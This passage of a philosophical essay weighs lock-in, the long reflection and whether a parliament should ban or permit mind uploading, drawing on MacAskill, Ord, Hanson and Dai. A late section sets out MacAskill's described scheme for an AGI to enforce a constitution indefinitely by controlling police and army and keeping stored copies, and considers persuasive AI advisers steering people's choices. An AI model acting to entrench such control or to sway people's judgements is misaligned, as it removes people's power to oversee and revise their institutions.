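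The design of new people is the most troubling case for anyone who judges a change by whether people later endorse it. MacAskill expects that a future dictator's subjects would probably support him sincerely, because they would have been designed to. Their approval would not be evidence that the regime was good. The prospect of contented successors is also not an argument for radical change in particular, since a society that wanted to preserve today's values forever could produce them just as easily.

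A government could also build up such control gradually, using ten secure years to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return may therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variation in how good the future could be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This figure is his own judgement rather than a calculation. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that he has good arguments for path dependence and persistence, but finds no evidence that the effects are predictably good or bad.

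That criticism matters here because the parliament can't work out which law to pass just from knowing that a law on uploading would last. But that knowledge does affect how much the parliament should give up to find out. If the effects lasted a thousand times longer, the 30, −20 and 10 in the example would become 30,000, −20,000 and 10,000, while the loss from running the trial would still be 2. The trial would then be better than the ban whenever b was below about 0.44, instead of one third.

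Hanson doubts that lock-in is as likely as MacAskill believes. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that living for ever isn't enough to keep anyone's values stable, since firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and their values still change a great deal. He also distinguishes two ways lock-in could happen. One power may take over the world and impose its values, or competition may gradually make the fittest values the most common. A ban on uploading might prevent the second, but a global ban would need a power strong enough to make the first possible.

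### The long reflection

MacAskill and Ord have proposed the most ambitious form of delay, which they call the long reflection. Humanity would first reduce its risk of extinction almost to zero. It would then work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. Suggested lengths for this period range from centuries to perhaps a million years.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements of the idea. In one of them, MacAskill points out that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious and still defended slavery, so people today have probably made mistakes as bad. He compares the reflection to the time someone might spend thinking before choosing a career. If humanity could last a billion years, spending 10,000 of them on reflection would be like spending about seven hours of an eighty-year life.

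The comparison overlooks that hundreds of generations would live and die during the reflection, whereas a person who thinks for seven hours is still there to enjoy her career. Bostrom counted about 150,000 deaths a day in 2003. At that rate, some 550 billion people would die in 10,000 years. He considers the daily deaths a reason to make enhancement available as quickly as possible, other things being equal, though he puts avoiding a permanent catastrophe first. The 10,000-year total would be far lower if people could use treatments for ageing during the reflection, but a very long life is itself a radical option.

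Intelligence augmentation raises the same problem. MacAskill includes higher intelligence, all else equal, among the things that would be good on almost any moral view, and he expects the people who reflect to be far more intelligent than we are. But large increases in intelligence might also change what those people value. They might then start reflecting after they had already taken one of the steps they were supposed to examine first.

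MacAskill has since generalised the proposal. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as any intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. A teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life can still see that an education will keep her options open. Similarly, a society might aim for wealth, knowledge, safety and good ways of settling arguments before it knows what to do with them.

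### Hanson's objections

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, gives two arguments against the proposal. The forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes the main passages. The first argument is that irreversible change is ordinary, because many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. He argues that preventing such change for centuries would take much stronger coordination than preventing a few particular disasters, such as nuclear war, and would in effect require a world government.

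He also argues that the delay would change people's values. They would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going for ever. This is a good point, and it means that the argument about radical options also applies to the delay. People who had grown up during the reflection would approve of it, but their approval would be suspect for the same reason as an upload's approval of uploading.

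In a 2026 comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord replied that Hanson was attacking a straw man. He said that neither he nor MacAskill had proposed stopping all new technology until the reflection is over. They would hold back only radical choices, such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and adopt each one if it passed an assessment.

Ord's reply answers much of the first objection if people can tell which choices are radical, but this could be difficult with uploading. A commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* doubts that anyone could fund research on Alzheimer's disease and ageing cells while forbidding everything that extends life beyond 120. Ruth might likewise reach a radical option through small steps, none of which looked like the choice the law was meant to restrict.

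Holding back even a few technologies takes power. MacAskill accepts that we may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. In his review of MacAskill, Hanson replies that central powers strong enough to promote reflection and limit competition might lock in values themselves, and that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk. In the example, the parliament can't count on delay to keep the choice open if the body that enforces the ban would prefer to make it permanent.

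The two stages may also be hard to keep apart. According to an entry on the EA Forum's *Long reflection* page, reducing the risk of extinction often conflicts with keeping moral options open. For example, a government might need to watch every laboratory to prevent an engineered plague, and doing so would settle questions about privacy that the reflection was meant to leave open.

The researcher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, raises another objection, this time to the argument that we should ensure humanity survives and leave moral questions to wiser descendants. Gloor answers that careful and compassionate people will avoid most bad futures if they end up in control, and that most of the danger comes from futures in which nobody like that is in control. A parliament that delays because it expects its successors to know better makes a similar assumption, namely that k is high and m is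 low.

Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, says that we are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad we are, and are easily misled by flattery and plausible arguments. He denies that the main thing we lack is time to think, and wants humanity to correct these flaws over a long period before it builds extremely powerful technologies. Ord largely agrees and regards this correction as part of the long reflection. He points to about three thousand years of moral progress, achieved without any formal plan, and would ideally allow thousands more years.

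Ord would have humanity make itself safe first and then reflect, but Dai thinks humanity can't be safe until it has mostly corrected itself, because collective overconfidence might lead people to end the process early.

Dai also raises two problems for viatopia: people have no agreed method of reflecting on values, and they often adopt moral views to gain status. If he is right, people given more time could disagree more, or agree for bad reasons.

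Part of the dispute is about present values. Some commenters on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* think Hanson rejects the long reflection because he doesn't much mind a future run by competing uploads. A reply, evidently by Hanson, says that such a world would contain a great deal he values, probably more than today's world does, and that he would prefer it to a reflection that never ended. So even a decision to postpone judgement depends on what people now think of the alternatives.

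### Why neither course is neutral

Leaving the question of uploading open favours some people's values over others'. During the delay, people who might have wanted to upload die, and those who want the world to stay as it is get what they want. If the parliament permits uploading instead, the people who move first may shape the world for everyone after them. In an example from MacAskill's Forethought essay, if star systems are easy to defend and belong to whoever reaches them first, the groups that happen to be powerful at that moment could keep them indefinitely.

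Binding successors to present values isn't neutral either, because it gives one generation a say over all later ones, including those that know more. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests limiting change to what people in 2026 could accept, since a society whose values we would hate has probably gone wrong. The commenter also admits that earlier civilisations might have used this rule to make wives obey their husbands for ever.

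We also can't settle the choice by promising to do whatever our successors want, since they might be glad of either decision, as Ruth would be. But we may still owe them some things whatever they come to value. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* suggests what these might be by extending the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth, which rational people want whatever else they want. A society may similarly need knowledge, safety from catastrophe and ways to avoid war whatever its aims are. This counts against designing our successors so that they can't disagree with us, though it doesn't oblige us to help bring about successors who enjoy cruelty, or to assume that they are right about it.

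Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. MacAskill quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should lapse after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". A modern precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

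An expiry date would give the parliament some of the option value of delay, but it works less well for permission than for a ban. Voters will mostly be unchanged when a ban on uploading runs out, but many may be uploads by the time a permission does, and renewal could be a formality. MacAskill suggests that some laws could expire after a fixed amount of computing instead of a number of years. If uploads ran a hundred times faster than biological people, they would experience a twenty-year law as lasting two thousand years.

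### Individual liberty and collective effects

Uploading may suit some people and not others, though the parliament has so far treated it as good or bad for everyone. This variation is the best argument for letting people choose for themselves. Suppose 30 per cent of people would gain 10 by uploading and 70 per cent would lose 10. Compared with a ban, uploading everyone would produce an average loss of 4 per person. If people chose for themselves and chose well, the average gain would be 3.

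But one person's upload can affect others. If widespread uploading also made everybody worse off by 4, perhaps by lowering wages or breaking up families, the average result would be 3 − 4 = −1. Free choice would then be worse than a ban, even though nobody had made a mistake about her own life.

The parliament may not have to choose between the two. If most of the harm came from mass copying, the parliament could keep most of the gain by letting Ruth upload once and restricting copies. It could also let people upload without letting them hold public office for centuries. Ruth's claim to decide what happens to her own brain is strong, but it doesn't extend to a million votes for her copies or a permanent seat in parliament.

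Bostrom supports individual choice about enhancement, provided it does not cause unacceptable damage to the social fabric. He also wants everyone to have access to enhancement, partly because this is fairer and partly because more people would then explore more kinds of life. Wide access would make a trial more informative, since approval from a varied group is harder to attribute to the tastes of a few enthusiasts, but it would also make the trial harder to reverse.

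### Lasting AI systems trained on present preferences

The officials who enforce a ban on uploading can retire or change their minds. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do roughly everything people can, might do neither. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes how a dominant power could use one to enforce a constitution indefinitely:

1. Train the AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
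2. Give it control of the police and the army, or make sure that their machines obey it.
3. Store copies in several places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what the American constitution means. Hanson's examples of firms and cities that change their values don't quite answer this, because no city can consult an unaltered copy of its founders. Hanson also notes that software decays in practice, but the stored copies are meant to prevent that. However, an unaltered copy would preserve its makers' mistakes along with their values. If they had written the constitution before anyone understood uploading, the AGI would keep applying their guesses about uploading.

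Present preferences are also less definite than this plan requires, since people often construct them on the spot. Kanwal and Tran give the example that people favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by its death rate. Engineers who trained a system on such answers might preserve the effects of a questionnaire's wording. Kanwal and Tran add that inequality shapes some preferences, such as those about work and obedience, so a lasting system could preserve the effects of an injustice as if they were what people really wanted.

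Letting an AI system improve on present preferences has its own risks. In an interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill says it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would have them offer arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, but leave the judgements to people, at least at first. This keeps more options open. But if Dai is right about how easily plausible arguments mislead us, a persuasive AI adviser could determine people's choices without any formal power.

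Suppose engineers train an AI adviser on today's surveys, in which most Americans say they don't want a brain implant to make them think faster. If people still use it unchanged in fifty years, it may give an eighty-year-old the answer she gave at thirty. The engineers could retrain it every few years on newer answers, but by then the adviser would have helped to shape them. To measure that influence, they could compare its users with people who had never used it, but there might be no such people left.
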